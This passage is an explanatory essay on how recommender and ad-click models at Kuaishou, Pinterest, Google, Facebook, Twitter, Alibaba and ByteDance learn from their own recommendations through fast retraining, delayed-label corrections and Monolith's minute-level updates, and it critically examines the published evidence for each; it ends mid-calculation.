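# Real-time training in recommender systems and what it shows about fast feedback loops

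## How a recommender learns from its own recommendations

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see next from a large catalogue, such as videos in a feed, products in a shop or advertisements beside a page. Large recommenders mostly use machine learning. A model estimates how likely the user is to watch, click or buy each item, and the system ranks items by that estimate. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its estimates, are learned from records of what users did earlier. Those users were mostly looking at pages that an earlier version of the model had arranged, so a recommender that retrains on its own logs learns partly from its own output.

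Some services now update their recommendation models' weights within minutes or seconds of a user's reaction, so one person's skip can change what other people see a minute later. This shorter delay might make a system amplify its own influence on users, or it might only let the system correct its mistakes sooner.

### One video, once round the loop

When a user opens Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, the phone requests a page of videos from the server. *Real-time Short Video Recommendation on Mobile Devices* (Gong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the server first retrieves thousands of candidates from the catalogue, then cuts them to hundreds by ranking and to tens by re-ranking. A page typically holds fewer than ten videos.

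To rank anything, the system needs a score for each pair of user and video. A common rule, which Rendle sets out in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021), gives every user and every item an embedding, a learned vector that stands for that one user or item, and takes the dot product of the two:

ŷ(i | c) = ⟨φ(c), ψ(i)⟩

Here c is the user and anything else known about the moment, i is the item, and φ and ψ map them to their embeddings. In larger systems, the embeddings feed into a neural network that uses the same weights for every prediction. Engineers call those weights the dense parameters and the embeddings the sparse parameters.

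Suppose the user's embedding is (1, 0.5) and the cooking video's is (0.8, −0.2). The score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which the usual logistic function turns into a 67% predicted chance that the user will watch to the end. That is high enough to put the video on the page, but the user swipes it away after two seconds. The system joins this impression (one showing of one item to one user) with the user's reaction to make a labelled example, which consists of the inputs the model had when it ranked the video and the label 0 for "not watched".

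Training then takes a small step to reduce the error in that prediction. For this model, the step subtracts a small multiple of each embedding from the other, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, the user's embedding becomes roughly (0.95, 0.51) and the video's (0.73, −0.23), and the score falls from 0.70 to 0.57. The video's score also falls from 0.80 to 0.73 for a second user, with embedding (1, 0), who has never seen it, because both predictions use the same video embedding. Once the new weights reach the servers, the cooking video ranks lower for users who didn't skip it.

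This path, from a model's output through users' reactions to a change in the model's own weights, is the output-to-weight loop.

### What the log leaves out

The log now holds one user's reaction to the cooking video, but none to the thousands of candidates that never reached the page. Some videos go unseen even after they reach the phone. Kuaishou's server sends extra videos to give a small model on the phone more to choose from, and when the app requests the next page, it discards any the user has not reached. Rendle points out that the items a user has not selected include both things the user dislikes and things the system should recommend in future, but the log alone does not separate the two.

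The reactions it does hold are hard to interpret. Someone who watches forty cooking videos in a month may love cooking, or the feed may have offered little else. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) explains that a user's preferences shape the present choice both directly and indirectly, since past choices determined what the system now recommends. Algorithmic confounding occurs when a platform models behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations, and so mixes users' own preferences with the effect of earlier recommendations. Other researchers, according to *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021), call this a feedback loop or closed loop feedback. If the deployed model favours popular items, the observed interactions lean towards popular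 items too.

Confounding also affects evaluation. A standard score for a ranking model is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one, with 0.5 meaning chance. Engineers usually compute it on logged impressions, and Chaney and colleagues warn that tests on confounded data favour systems that resemble the one that produced the data. A higher AUC on yesterday's log can therefore mean that a model predicts users' preferences better, or that it more closely resembles the earlier recommender.

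The direct remedy is exploration, which means showing some items the model does not rank highest in order to learn about them. The drawback is that some of those items will be bad. Pinterest, an image-sharing service whose users save images ("Pins") to boards, uses a milder, related method for testing. Xia, Badani and colleagues report in *TransAct* (2023) that the company shuffles the order of recommendations in a very small share of sessions and evaluates its ranking model only on those. Shuffling removes the advantage of a high position on the page, but users still don't see Pins that weren't selected to be shown.

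### Three clocks

"Real-time" may refer to any of three delays in a recommender, and a system can be quick on one and slow on another.

The input clock measures how soon a click enters the user's recorded history and changes the next ranking, without any change to the model's weights. In the simplest case, which Rendle describes, a user is represented by the average embedding of the items in their history, so watching one more video shifts the average immediately, with no training. On Kuaishou, a swipe triggers the small model on the phone, which immediately reorders the remaining candidates. Gong and colleagues estimate that sending the same feedback through the servers first would take tens of seconds to several minutes.

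How often a recommender updates its inputs can by itself make a considerable difference to its accuracy, and the size of the effect depends on what the model is trained to predict. *PinnerFormer* (2022) compares Pinterest user embeddings recomputed in real time with ones recomputed in periodic batches. It measures Recall@10, the share of relevant items that appear in the top ten. Moving to batches reduced Recall@10 by 13.9% for a model trained to predict the user's next action, and by 8.3% for one trained to predict all of the user's positive actions over a longer period.

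The label clock measures how long the system waits before it treats silence as a "no". The system can detect a skip quickly, but a purchase may come days after the impression. If it closes the example early, it records a false negative for an item the user was about to buy. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) finds that the later a positive reaction comes, the more likely it is to have entered the data as a negative. Designers balance speed against label accuracy very differently, even for the same kind of product. For live streams on Kuaishou, *Ensure Timeliness and Accuracy* (2024) cuts the observation window to thirty seconds and counts leaving the stream as an explicit "no". *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) trains on both immediate actions and a separate set of actions gathered over several days, because the actions most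 important to its ranking are rare and late.

The weight clock measures when changed weights reach users. Under batch training, a company trains a model at intervals on stored data, then replaces the model in service with the new one. Under online training, the model trains on examples as they arrive, and the system sends new weights to the served copy at short intervals. The update interval is the time between releases of new weights. Xia and colleagues report that Pinterest retrained its feed-ranking model from scratch twice a week. *Lambda Learner* (2020) puts the usual batch interval at 8 to 24 hours, the time needed to prepare the data and retrain. ByteDance's Monolith updates at intervals of minutes.

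A system can update its weights often and still have a long update lag, which is the time from a recommendation to the first served weights changed by the user's reaction to it. If a batch system takes a full interval T to prepare and train on each batch while the next one accumulates, a reaction takes between T and nearly 2T to have any effect, depending on when it arrives. With T at 24 hours, that is up to two days. *WeiPS* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2020), which describes online training at the Chinese social network Weibo, reports that new parameters reach the serving machines within seconds, but matching impressions to reactions takes minutes because the system has to wait for users to act. Weibo's update lag is therefore a matter of minutes, and sending weights faster would hardly shorten it.

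Data memory is also a separate property. It is the age of the oldest data that still has appreciable weight in training. The model that Pinterest tested on live users had learned from two weeks of logs. Retraining from scratch drops older examples completely. A model that trains online may change every minute and still be influenced by examples from months ago, particularly in the embeddings of rare items, which few new examples overwrite. Data memory does not limit what the model can take as input. *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Pinterest model that reads years of each user's actions but was trained on two weeks of data.

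### Why a quick feed proves little

Pinterest also provides the clearest example of how easily an observer can mistake updates to a model's inputs for updates to its weights. *Rethinking Personalized Ranking at Pinterest* (Xu, Zhai and Rosenberg, 2022) reports that the ranking model was too responsive when engineers first fed it users' latest actions. After a user engaged with one Pin about food, the next refresh filled the page with more food.

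The click had only changed the model's input, though anyone watching that page would say the model had learned from it. The production model that Pinterest described a year later took in each user's last 100 actions in real time, but its weights did not change for days. A system that retrains the user's embedding after every click could produce the same page of food. The user could not see the difference, which would show up in a test with the weights frozen or in other people's feeds, since changes to item embeddings or dense parameters affect those too. On Kuaishou even a careful outsider would struggle to tell, because the phone reorders videos after each swipe while the server's ranking model trains online.

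Fast inputs can narrow a feed without fast training, so any claim about harm needs to distinguish the two. In Pinterest's live test, for example, the group whose model read recent actions saved 11% more Pins than a control group whose model did not, but the variety of topics they saw fell by 2 to 3%. Xia and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's attention to short-term interest, and they reduced it to about 1% by hiding a random stretch of up to 24 hours of recent actions during training.

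A recommender whose weights update slowly still learns from the results of its own outputs. The same engineers saw a larger improvement once the new model served all traffic than the trial had suggested. They attributed the difference to this loop, in which a more responsive page drew more clicks, the clicks entered the training data, and retraining compounded the effect. This is an informed interpretation, since they give no figure for the effect and a full launch leaves no untouched group for comparison. If they are right, inputs that update quickly change the data a model later trains on, even when its weights update slowly.

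### Two expectations about speed

The engineering case for updating a model's weights quickly starts from concept drift, which is change over time in the relation between the model's inputs and the behaviour it must predict. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Monolith* that a user's interest can shift from one minute to the next, so models should update as close to real time as possible. At Pinterest, a new model's advantage shrank over two weeks without retraining, and retraining on fresh data raised engagement again. On this view, a fast loop corrects errors sooner. If the system overrates the cooking video, users skip it, and the sooner the model trains on those skips, the fewer people are shown the video.

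A fast loop may instead entrench a system's early errors. In simulations, Chaney and colleagues found that the feedback loop increases the overlap between what different users consume, an effect called homogenization, and that more cycles amplify it. A shorter update interval means more cycles per day. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) simulated a recommender that trains on choices it has influenced, to approximate online training. An item's popularity varied widely between runs, which suggests that chance played a large part in what became popular. Both studies used simulated users whose behaviour the modellers specified.

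*Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (Benczúr, Kocsis and Pálovics, 2018) contains arguments for both views. Continuous training overwrites old parameters, which removes patterns that no longer hold. But a system that discards each example after use cannot revisit it, so a poor early decision is hard to undo.

A recommender seems more likely to correct its first estimate of a video if that estimate is too high than if it is too low. An overrated video gets shown, so viewers' reactions can correct the error, but an underrated one may never get shown, and then training has no reactions to learn from, however short the update lag. The underrated video may still get shown if the model learns from similar videos to rate it higher, or if the system explores by showing some videos it rates low.

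If the first five viewers happen to love the cooking video, a batch system still collects the rest of the day's reactions before it updates its weights, so the lucky start averages out. An online system may promote the video based on those five reactions. It will also receive the next five hundred reactions sooner, and they may well reverse the promotion, unless being promoted itself makes people more inclined to watch.

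The loop gain is the factor by which one pass through the feedback loop multiplies a small deviation. The deviation grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If the gain per pass stays the same, updating more often brings the same outcome sooner. But with more frequent updates, each pass is based on fewer reactions, which may change the gain.

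## Ad-click models at Google, Facebook and Twitter: fresh weights and late clicks

Advertising companies were retraining click models quickly years before ByteDance described Monolith. Many advertisers pay only when someone clicks, so the company selling the space must estimate how likely a click is on every ad it might show. The available ads change constantly as campaigns start and end.

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system behind the ads on Google's search pages. An auction determines which ads appear, in what order and at what price, based partly on each advertiser's bid and a model's estimate of how likely a click is. The model's weights therefore help determine which ads people see.

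### Learning from one impression at a time

Google's model was a logistic regression with billions of weights, one for each feature of the query, the ad or the context. Any one impression has only a few hundred features. For each impression the model computes

p = σ(w · x)

where x lists the features present, w holds the weights and σ is the logistic function. Once the label y is known (1 for a click, 0 for none), the gradient of the error is (p − y)x. Online gradient descent takes a small step against that gradient, as in the cooking-video example, and moves on to the next impression. The trainer needs each example only once, so it can learn from a stream.

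Google used a variant called FTRL-Proximal, short for "follow the (proximally) regularized leader". After each example it picks the weights that minimise

g₁:ₜ · w + ½ Σₛ aₛ‖w − wₛ‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term uses the sum of all gradients so far and favours weights that would have reduced past errors. The second, whose coefficients aₛ follow from the step size, keeps the new weights close to earlier ones. The third penalises non-zero weights. The method gives the same weights as online gradient descent when λ = 0, but with λ above zero, a feature's weight stays at exactly zero until enough evidence accumulates for it. Google copied its model to many data centres, so having fewer non-zero weights saved a lot of memory. McMahan's earlier paper, *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader and Mirror Descent*, presented the method as a hybrid of two older ones.

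The step size matters more for feedback. Google gave each feature its own, which shrinks as evidence about that feature builds up:

step = α / (β + √(sum of the feature's past squared gradients))

If two ads each get clicks on 5% of impressions, but one has 100 impressions and the other has a million, the step for the newer ad is about 69 times as large. This assumes β = 1 and uses McMahan and colleagues' approximation for the sum. A few lucky clicks can raise the new ad's estimate substantially and win it more auctions, while the established ad's estimate barely moves. The model therefore adapts quickly to new ads, while old data continues to shape its estimates for established ones. Separate step sizes cut the model's AUC loss (1 minus AUC) by 11.2%, and the team considered even a 1% reduction large.

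The engineers knew that the model influenced the data it learned from. They used the same step sizes to calculate an uncertainty score, which takes little compute and can help control exploration. They also fitted a correction to keep predictions calibrated, meaning that ads with a predicted click rate of 5% get clicks 5% of the time. But they warn that, because of the feedback loop, this correction has no theoretical guarantees without strong extra assumptions. Correcting the predictions changes which ads are shown, so the clicks used to fit the correction may no longer represent the ads now being shown. Bottou and colleagues studied the same problem in their work on ad placement.

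### How fast a click model ages

Facebook had over 750 million daily users and a million active advertisers when its engineers published *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). Their model passed each ad impression through decision trees and fed the results into a logistic regression. The combination beat either part alone by more than 3%.

To see how quickly such a model goes stale, they trained it on one day of data and tested it on each of the next six days. They measured accuracy by normalised entropy, the model's average log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the overall click rate, so lower is better. Accuracy worsened as the gap between training and testing grew. Retraining daily instead of weekly lowered normalised entropy by about 1%, a meaningful gain, though smaller than the one from the better model. The test used logged impressions,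 so it measured how far users and ads had drifted, but not what happens when a fresher model chooses the next day's ads.

Rebuilding the trees could take more than a day, so the engineers proposed retraining them daily or every few days and updating the logistic regression in near real time. This required labels in near real time too, but a user who ignores an ad sends no signal.

Facebook handled late clicks with a program called an online joiner, and ByteDance's Monolith also uses one. The joiner puts each impression in a queue under the ID of the request that produced it. If a click with that ID arrives before the waiting window ends, the joiner labels the impression 1; otherwise, it labels it 0. It then sends the labeled example to the trainer. A longer window catches more clicks but uses more memory and delays the training data.

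### When the click stream stalls

The joiner cannot tell whether a user didn't click or the click record failed to arrive. Suppose an ad has a true click rate of 2% and its advertiser bids $1 per click, so each showing is worth about two cents to Facebook. At noon a fault in the data pipeline delays the click records, while people keep clicking and impressions keep entering the queue.

As each window runs out, the joiner finds no matching click and writes a 0. The trainer now receives thousands of examples in a row without a click and correctly lowers its estimates. Its prediction for the ad drops from 2% to, say, 0.1%, and the expected value of showing the ad drops from two cents to a tenth of a cent. Since that value helps determine whether an ad appears, the system shows fewer ads, even though nothing about users or advertisers has changed.

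During the fault, every label is 0 regardless of which ads the system shows, so the estimates would fall even without feedback. Feedback would matter once the click records return, because an ad that is no longer shown by then, like any other underrated item, can't get the clicks that would raise its estimate. A daily batch system could make the same mistake, but its engineers would have hours to notice the missing clicks before the new weights went live.

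Facebook's engineers describe a safeguard that automatically disconnects the trainer from the joiner when the distribution of the training data changes abruptly, so the served model keeps its last good weights. Some genuine sudden changes would presumably also trigger it, and it could miss a fault that loses only a few per cent of clicks. The engineers offer the stall as an example of what can go wrong and give no figures from an actual outage.

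### Sofas and phone cases

Late reactions cause a milder version of the same error every day, even when the pipeline works correctly. The problem is worst for conversions, the purchases or other actions that advertisers hope will follow a click. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) measured the delay in two datasets in *Real Negatives Matter*. In public logs from the advertising company Criteo, 35% of conversions came within fifteen minutes of the click, compared with about 55% on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site.

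Suppose an ad for sofas and an ad for phone cases each get 1,000 clicks. The sofa ad eventually leads to 100 purchases, a conversion rate of 10%, but only 35 of them come within fifteen minutes. The phone-case ad leads to 60, a rate of 6%, and 54 of them come within fifteen minutes. A training system that finalizes each click's label after fifteen minutes records the 65 later sofa buyers as people who didn't buy. It therefore learns conversion rates of 3.5% for the sofa ad and 5.4% for the phone-case ad, and wrongly ranks the phone-case ad higher.

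If the trainer waits thirty days, it gets both rates right, but by then its newest example is a month old and either campaign may have ended. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measures how much information is lost with a shorter wait. In the Criteo logs, the label after twelve hours carries 0.24 nats (a unit of information) about who eventually buys, less than half the 0.52 nats in the label after thirty days. At short windows, a simple classifier trained on the early labels scored about 0.02 lower in AUC than one trained on the final labels. Longer waits always looked better in that test because its dataset was fixed and couldn't go stale.

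### Twitter trains first and corrects later

Twitter trained its model on video-ad impressions without waiting to see whether users clicked. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be "very damaging", but gives no figures. The system sent each impression to the trainer immediately with the label 0, and if the user clicked later, sent it again with the label 1. It released new weights every ten minutes.

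This adds many false negatives to the data, but in a predictable way. Once all its purchases have been recorded, the sofa ad has produced 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, so a naive model learns a rate of 100/1,100, or 9.1%. In general, if the true rate is p, the model learns b = p/(1 + p). Fake negative calibration lets the model learn b, then converts it back with p = b/(1 − b), which gives the true rate of 10%. The fake negative weighted loss instead multiplies each positive's contribution to training by 1 + p and each negative's by (1 − p)(1 + p), using the model's own estimate of p.

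Ktena and colleagues compared these with three other loss functions. For the offline test, they trained on 668 million examples from four days and tested on the next day. The accuracy columns below show the percentage reduction in cross-entropy relative to a model that always predicts the average click rate. All results are for a neural network.

| Loss function | Treatment of an impression with no click yet | Offline accuracy gain | Live accuracy gain | Live revenue per 1,000 requests (log loss = 100) |
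|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | A plain negative | 7.81% | 7.68% | 100 |
| Delayed feedback loss | Possibly a late click, with an exponential delay | 12.11% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Positive-unlabelled loss | Unlabelled; a later click reverses the earlier step | 13.57% | 12.27% | 137 |
| Fake negative weighted | A negative with a corrected weight | 13.54% | 13.39% | 155 |
| Fake negative calibration | A negative, with the final prediction corrected | 13.58% | 13.37% | 154 |

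The last three are practically tied offline. They differed in the live test, where the model with the positive-unlabelled loss diverged after two days. Its live figures come from before that point. A model that trains continuously on a stream can go wrong in ways that a single offline run doesn't reveal. On Criteo's smaller dataset, the corrections barely improved a plain logistic regression, but the log loss had the advantage of data without the added false negatives.

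The 55% revenue gain should be treated with some caution because the test lasted a week and ignored advertisers' budgets, which normally limit how often a popular ad can appear. Each version also served only 1% of traffic and trained mostly on ads that the production model had chosen. The test therefore shows that correcting the labels helps, but it can't show much about a model that learns from its own choices.

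The calibration formula is also limited to purchases that have already arrived. In the sofa example, if only 35 of the 100 purchases have arrived, the formula gives 35/1,000, the same 3.5% as before. In steady traffic this evens out, because purchases from last week's clicks arrive today and make up for those still missing. A new ad has no clicks from last week, so its estimate is too low until its buyers have had time to decide.

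### Adding the real negatives, then modelling the delay

Alibaba's method, DEFER, waits fifteen minutes before assigning a first label. Later it sends every example through again with its true label, including the true negatives. For the sofa ad, this makes 2,000 examples, of which 135 (35 + 100) are positive, or 6.75%. A second model estimates how likely each example is to be a false negative, and DEFER uses that estimate to reweight the data so that the share of positives returns to 10%. Sending only the late positives through again would over-represent slow buyers among the inputs, but DEFER avoids this because every click appears twice.

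Gu and colleagues trained on each hour of the Criteo logs and predicted the next. A model that stopped training before the test began reached an AUC of 0.8075. One that kept training on uncorrected fifteen-minute labels reached only 0.7989, so fresh weights with wrong labels were worse here than stale weights. On Taobao, where more buyers decide quickly, the same uncorrected training helped. On Criteo, elapsed-time sampling, an earlier method that waits for a short window and then resubmits only the late positives, reached 0.8373. DEFER reached 0.8394, and an "oracle" model that had the final labels from the start reached 0.8429.

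*Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that these methods often assume the delay pattern stays the same between training and use. A sale with a deadline may make people buy sooner, and a correction fitted to last week's slower buyers would then overestimate how many purchases are still to come.

A newer method from Kuaishou learns the delay separately. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, start from the identity

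rate within the short window = rate within 30 days × share of buyers who act within the short window

For the sofa this is 10% × 0.35 = 3.5%, and for the phone case 6% × 0.90 = 5.4%. Given the share, the model can calculate the thirty-day rate from labels that are an hour old. TWICE learns the share from purchases as they arrive and allows for changes in past traffic. Otherwise, an ad whose traffic doubled this morning would seem to have unusually quick buyers because most of its clicks are recent.

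With hourly updates on the Criteo logs, TWICE closed 81.8% of the AUC gap between uncorrected training and an oracle, compared with 43.8% for elapsed-time sampling. Its advantage over the best competing method was largest for purchases made two weeks or more after the click. In an eight-day live test on 10% of traffic, it raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% over a production model that already corrected for delay. Kuaishou then deployed it to all traffic. The gain is much smaller than Twitter's, but it was measured against a much stronger baseline.

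### What a loop of minutes can learn from

When a purchase comes a week after the click, the update lag is at least a week, however often the model is updated. Updates made within minutes therefore rely on quick reactions such as clicks, skips and short views. In the sofa example, the phone-case ad wins the first hour's auctions, so the sofa ad then gets fewer clicks that could lead to late purchases. By the time the early sofa buyers have paid, the system may have little recent evidence in favour of the sofa ad.

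The same bias can enter through the choice of what to predict. Alibaba tested DEFER live on a model that predicts whether a user will add an item to the cart within a day. For purchases within seven days, the live test that Gu and colleagues report used a model trained offline on thirty days of data, which they explain by business requirements and the cost of real-time updates. Even so, the faster loop learned from cart additions, which happen sooner than purchases and show less commitment.

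Corrected losses are one way to address this worry, and the results from Alibaba and Kuaishou show that they recover much of the late signal. But the signal they recover is partly an average. In TWICE, a late purchase updates only the delay model, which sorts clicks into broad groups by ten fields such as device and type of advertiser. If one ad's customers are much slower to buy than the rest of its group, TWICE will still underrate that ad. Slow buyers are also harder to predict. In *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, even the oracle did worse on them.

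The other approach is to run slower models beside the fast one. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* describes how Twitch, a live-streaming site, uses a fast model for short viewing and separate models for chatting, following and spending. The separate models learn from fourteen days of reactions, because viewers follow a channel nearly 90 times less often than they click on one. Twitch ranks channels by adding up the models' predictions. When the engineers trained one model on all the data, the plentiful short views dominated, and the model became more than 4% worse at ranking channels that people would watch for longer. In a live test, using separate models increased daily viewers by 0.09% and revenue per user by 0.56% among committed viewers.

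Slower models keep the late signal available, but people still have to decide how much weight to give it. For new and occasional viewers, Twitch prioritizes short viewing and gives very little weight to anything else, because it wants them to come back. It has therefore chosen to base those viewers' feeds mostly on the quick signal.

Recent work predicts even later outcomes. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) extends the corrections from whether a user buys to how much they spend. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) also accounts for refunds, which come after the purchase and indicate regret better than anything in a click log. But if a disappointed buyer keeps the item, there is no later label to correct the model with.

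## ByteDance's Monolith: new weights every minute

Sending fresh weights to the machines that serve users gets harder as a model grows. At ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, a recommendation model usually takes up several terabytes, most of it embeddings. Copying a whole model to these machines would strain the network and require enough memory for two copies, and they have to keep answering requests during the transfer. Liu and colleagues designed Monolith to send only the embeddings that have changed since the last update.

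### From a like to new weights

Suppose a service that runs on Monolith shows a user the cooking video. The server saves the inputs it used for the ranking in a queue, with a key that identifies the request. If the user likes the video, a record of the like goes into a second queue. Both queues run on Kafka, open-source software that stores a stream of records for other programs to read.

A joiner like Facebook's, built on the stream-processing software Flink, pairs the two records by that key, whichever arrives first. The joiner moves inputs that have waited a long time from memory to disk, so a purchase made days after the impression can still become a training example, though the model trains without it until then.

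Most impressions lead to no reaction, so the joiner discards many of the negative examples. This inflates the model's estimates, and the servers correct for it when they make a prediction. If users like 2% of the videos they see and the joiner keeps one negative in ten, likes make up 17% of the training data. Dividing the predicted odds by ten brings the estimate back to 2%.

The joiner writes the remaining examples to another queue for the training machines. Monolith keeps two copies of the model on separate groups of machines called parameter servers. The training copy changes with every small batch of examples, while the serving copy supplies the weights for live rankings. For each batch, a worker machine fetches the weights it needs from the training copy, computes the gradients and sends them back. The training servers apply the gradients and add the ID of each changed embedding to a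 list of "touched keys".

Every minute or so, the training servers send the embeddings on that list to the serving copy, which replaces the old versions while still answering requests. The next person whose page might include the cooking video gets a ranking based on the video's new embedding.

The examples also go into long-term storage. When engineers change a model's architecture, they train the new version with one pass through the stored data, then put it into service and switch it to the live queue. The new version can therefore learn from examples much older than those in the live stream.

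Liu and colleagues give an example of how much data these updates involve. An embedding of 1,024 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up about 4 KB. If 100,000 IDs change in a minute, the update is

4 KB × 100,000 ≈ 400 MB

or about 7 MB per second. Sending a four-terabyte model in full every minute would take 10,000 times as much. A video that gets a thousand reactions in a minute adds only one embedding to the update, but if the servers sent updates every ten seconds, they might send that embedding six times. Shorter intervals therefore use more bandwidth even when the number of reactions stays the same.

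### Fast embeddings and a slow network

The dense parameters reach the serving copy only once a day, at a quiet time such as midnight. Liu and colleagues argue that these weights change much more slowly than embeddings. Every example contributes to the dense parameters, and the training method blends each new step with many earlier ones, so a minute of data hardly changes them. The cooking video's embedding changes only when the video appears in an example, and a burst of reactions can change it a lot.

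For most of the day, the serving copy combines new embeddings with older dense parameters. Suppose a prediction is one dense weight multiplied by one embedding value. By the afternoon, training has moved the weight from 1.0 to 1.1 and the embedding from 0.8 to 0.7, so the training copy predicts 0.77. The serving copy has received the new embedding but not the new weight, so it predicts 0.70. Liu and colleagues say they have seen no obvious loss from such mismatches, but they give no measurements.

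The output-to-weight loop therefore runs at two speeds. Within minutes, reactions to the cooking video can change its predicted appeal to everyone, as well as the predictions for the people who reacted. The way the network combines embeddings changes only in the daily update. The fast updates probably cover much more than users and videos, since one production model had around 1,000 embedding tables. If one of them holds an embedding for each video category, the embedding for a popular category would change in nearly every update.

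### A separate vector for each ID

Many systems save memory by using a fixed-size embedding table, so some IDs share an embedding. If a cooking video shares one with a football clip, likes for the cooking video also change the football clip's score. Frequent updates would spread that error quickly.

Monolith uses cuckoo hashing to give each ID its own embedding. The embeddings are stored in two tables, and each ID has one possible slot in each table, so finding its embedding takes at most two lookups. A new ID goes into its slot in the first table, and any ID already there moves to its slot in the second. That may displace another ID, and the moves continue until every ID has a place. If the moves form a loop, the system reorganises the tables.

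The team used 25 million public film ratings to test the effect of sharing embeddings between IDs. Making about 8% of user IDs and 3% of film IDs share embeddings lowered the model's AUC throughout training. In a production model at ByteDance, separate embeddings also outperformed a baseline that built each ID's embedding by adding two shared vectors.

Giving every ID its own embedding would soon exhaust memory, so an ID gets one only after it has appeared a certain number of times. A second filter rejects some IDs at random, and an embedding expires if its ID stays inactive too long. Liu and colleagues reason that rare IDs have too little data to learn from and that old ones seldom come back.

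Both rules could also affect which videos users see. A new video has no embedding of its own, so the system has to decide whether to show it based on its other features. If the system stops showing a video, users stop reacting to it, so its embedding may eventually expire, erasing what the system learned from earlier reactions. Liu and colleagues don't measure either effect.

### Replaying a week of ad clicks

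To test how often weights should change, the team used seven days of public ad logs from Criteo. They trained a standard click model on the first five days, then divided the last two into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces, for update intervals of roughly five hours, one hour and thirty minutes. For each piece, they copied the latest weights to the serving model, scored its predictions, and then trained on the piece, so they always scored predictions on clicks not yet used in training. The comparison model stopped training after the fifth day.

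| Update interval | AUC with online training (%) | AUC without it (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Online training helped at every interval, and shorter intervals were better. Shortening the interval from five hours to one added 0.12 points, but shortening it again to thirty minutes added only 0.02. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval "should be as short as possible", although the shortest interval in the replay was thirty minutes and Monolith updates about every minute. If each further halving added another 0.02 points, which seems generous given how quickly the gains shrank, going from thirty minutes to one minute would add about 0.1.

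Retraining every night would also provide some of the benefit without online training, since the comparison model went two days without an update. The replay doesn't test Monolith's actual schedule, because it copies the dense parameters along with the embeddings every time. It also leaves out the problem of late labels, because it makes every click available as soon as training reaches the impression.

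Like Facebook's test of ageing click models, the replay uses a fixed log, so it cannot show amplification. If the model wrongly raises its estimate for one ad after a few lucky clicks, the next thirty minutes of the log still contain the same impressions.

### A gain that is hard to interpret

The team also ran a seven-day live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, in which the model's predictions could influence the data. They report that daily AUC was 14.0% to 18.1% higher with online training than with batch training, averaging 16.0% higher. That average is more than thirty times the largest relative gain in the replay, which was under 0.5%.

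It is also very large by the standards of ByteDance's later work. In *LONGER*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a new model for ads on Douyin, the company's short-video app in China. The model raised AUC from 0.840 to 0.853, a gain of 1.57%, and they consider even a 0.1% gain significant in industry. The two ad models may differ a great deal, but it would be surprising if changing only the training schedule did ten times as much as a new architecture.

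Liu and colleagues do not give the AUC of either version, so the percentages are difficult to check. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, a gain of 18.1% implies that the batch version scored at most 0.847 that day. Their plot for a production recommendation model runs from about 0.77 to 0.79. Starting from 0.78, a 16% gain would bring the ad model to 0.90. If the team measured the gain only on the part of AUC above chance, 0.78 would rise to about 0.82, which is more believable but still a big improvement.

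The batch model may have been very out of date during the test. Liu and colleagues do not say how often they retrained it, and it would have had no embeddings for ads that began after its last update. This could explain some of the gap, but the model in the replay lost far less even though it was up to two days old.

The team may also have scored the two versions on different impressions. In a live experiment, each version normally chooses ads for its own group of users, and the team would calculate its AUC from those users' clicks. Liu and colleagues do not describe scoring both versions on the same impressions. If they didn't score them that way, the AUC comparison depends on which ads each version chose as well as how well it predicted clicks.

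For example, suppose two versions both predict every ad's click rate exactly. The first gives half its impressions to ads that people click 2% of the time and half to ads that people click 10% of the time. Its AUC is 0.68. The second replaces the 2% ads with ads that people click 8% of the time. Its users click 50% more often, but its AUC is only 0.53 because the ads it shows are nearly equally good.

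The live test may understate the advantage of online training if that training removed weak ads from ByteDance's pages, or overstate it if users saw a more uneven mix of ads as a result. The online version may also have had an easier test if it trained mostly on clicks from its own test group, since it would then have been predicting reactions to a selection of ads much like the one it had learned from minutes earlier. Chaney and colleagues warn of this bias in tests on confounded data.

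The team could fix this by scoring both versions on the same impressions, preferably ones that neither version chose. Pinterest does this in part by shuffling a small share of its sessions. This would only improve the measurement of accuracy. To find out whether faster updates amplify a model's influence, the team would also need to compare versions that differ only in their update interval, and measure whether impressions become concentrated on fewer ads, whether each user sees less variety, or whether users' behaviour changes. Neither the replay nor the live test measures any of these.

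### Losing a day of learning

If a training server fails, it restarts from its last snapshot, a saved copy of its weights, and loses any updates made since. Liu and colleagues found that saving a snapshot once a day caused almost no loss of quality. This surprised them, because they had expected such rapid updates to require frequent snapshots.

They explain this with a calculation. Suppose 1,000 servers share the model, and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on any day. One server then fails about every ten days:

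1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 failures a day

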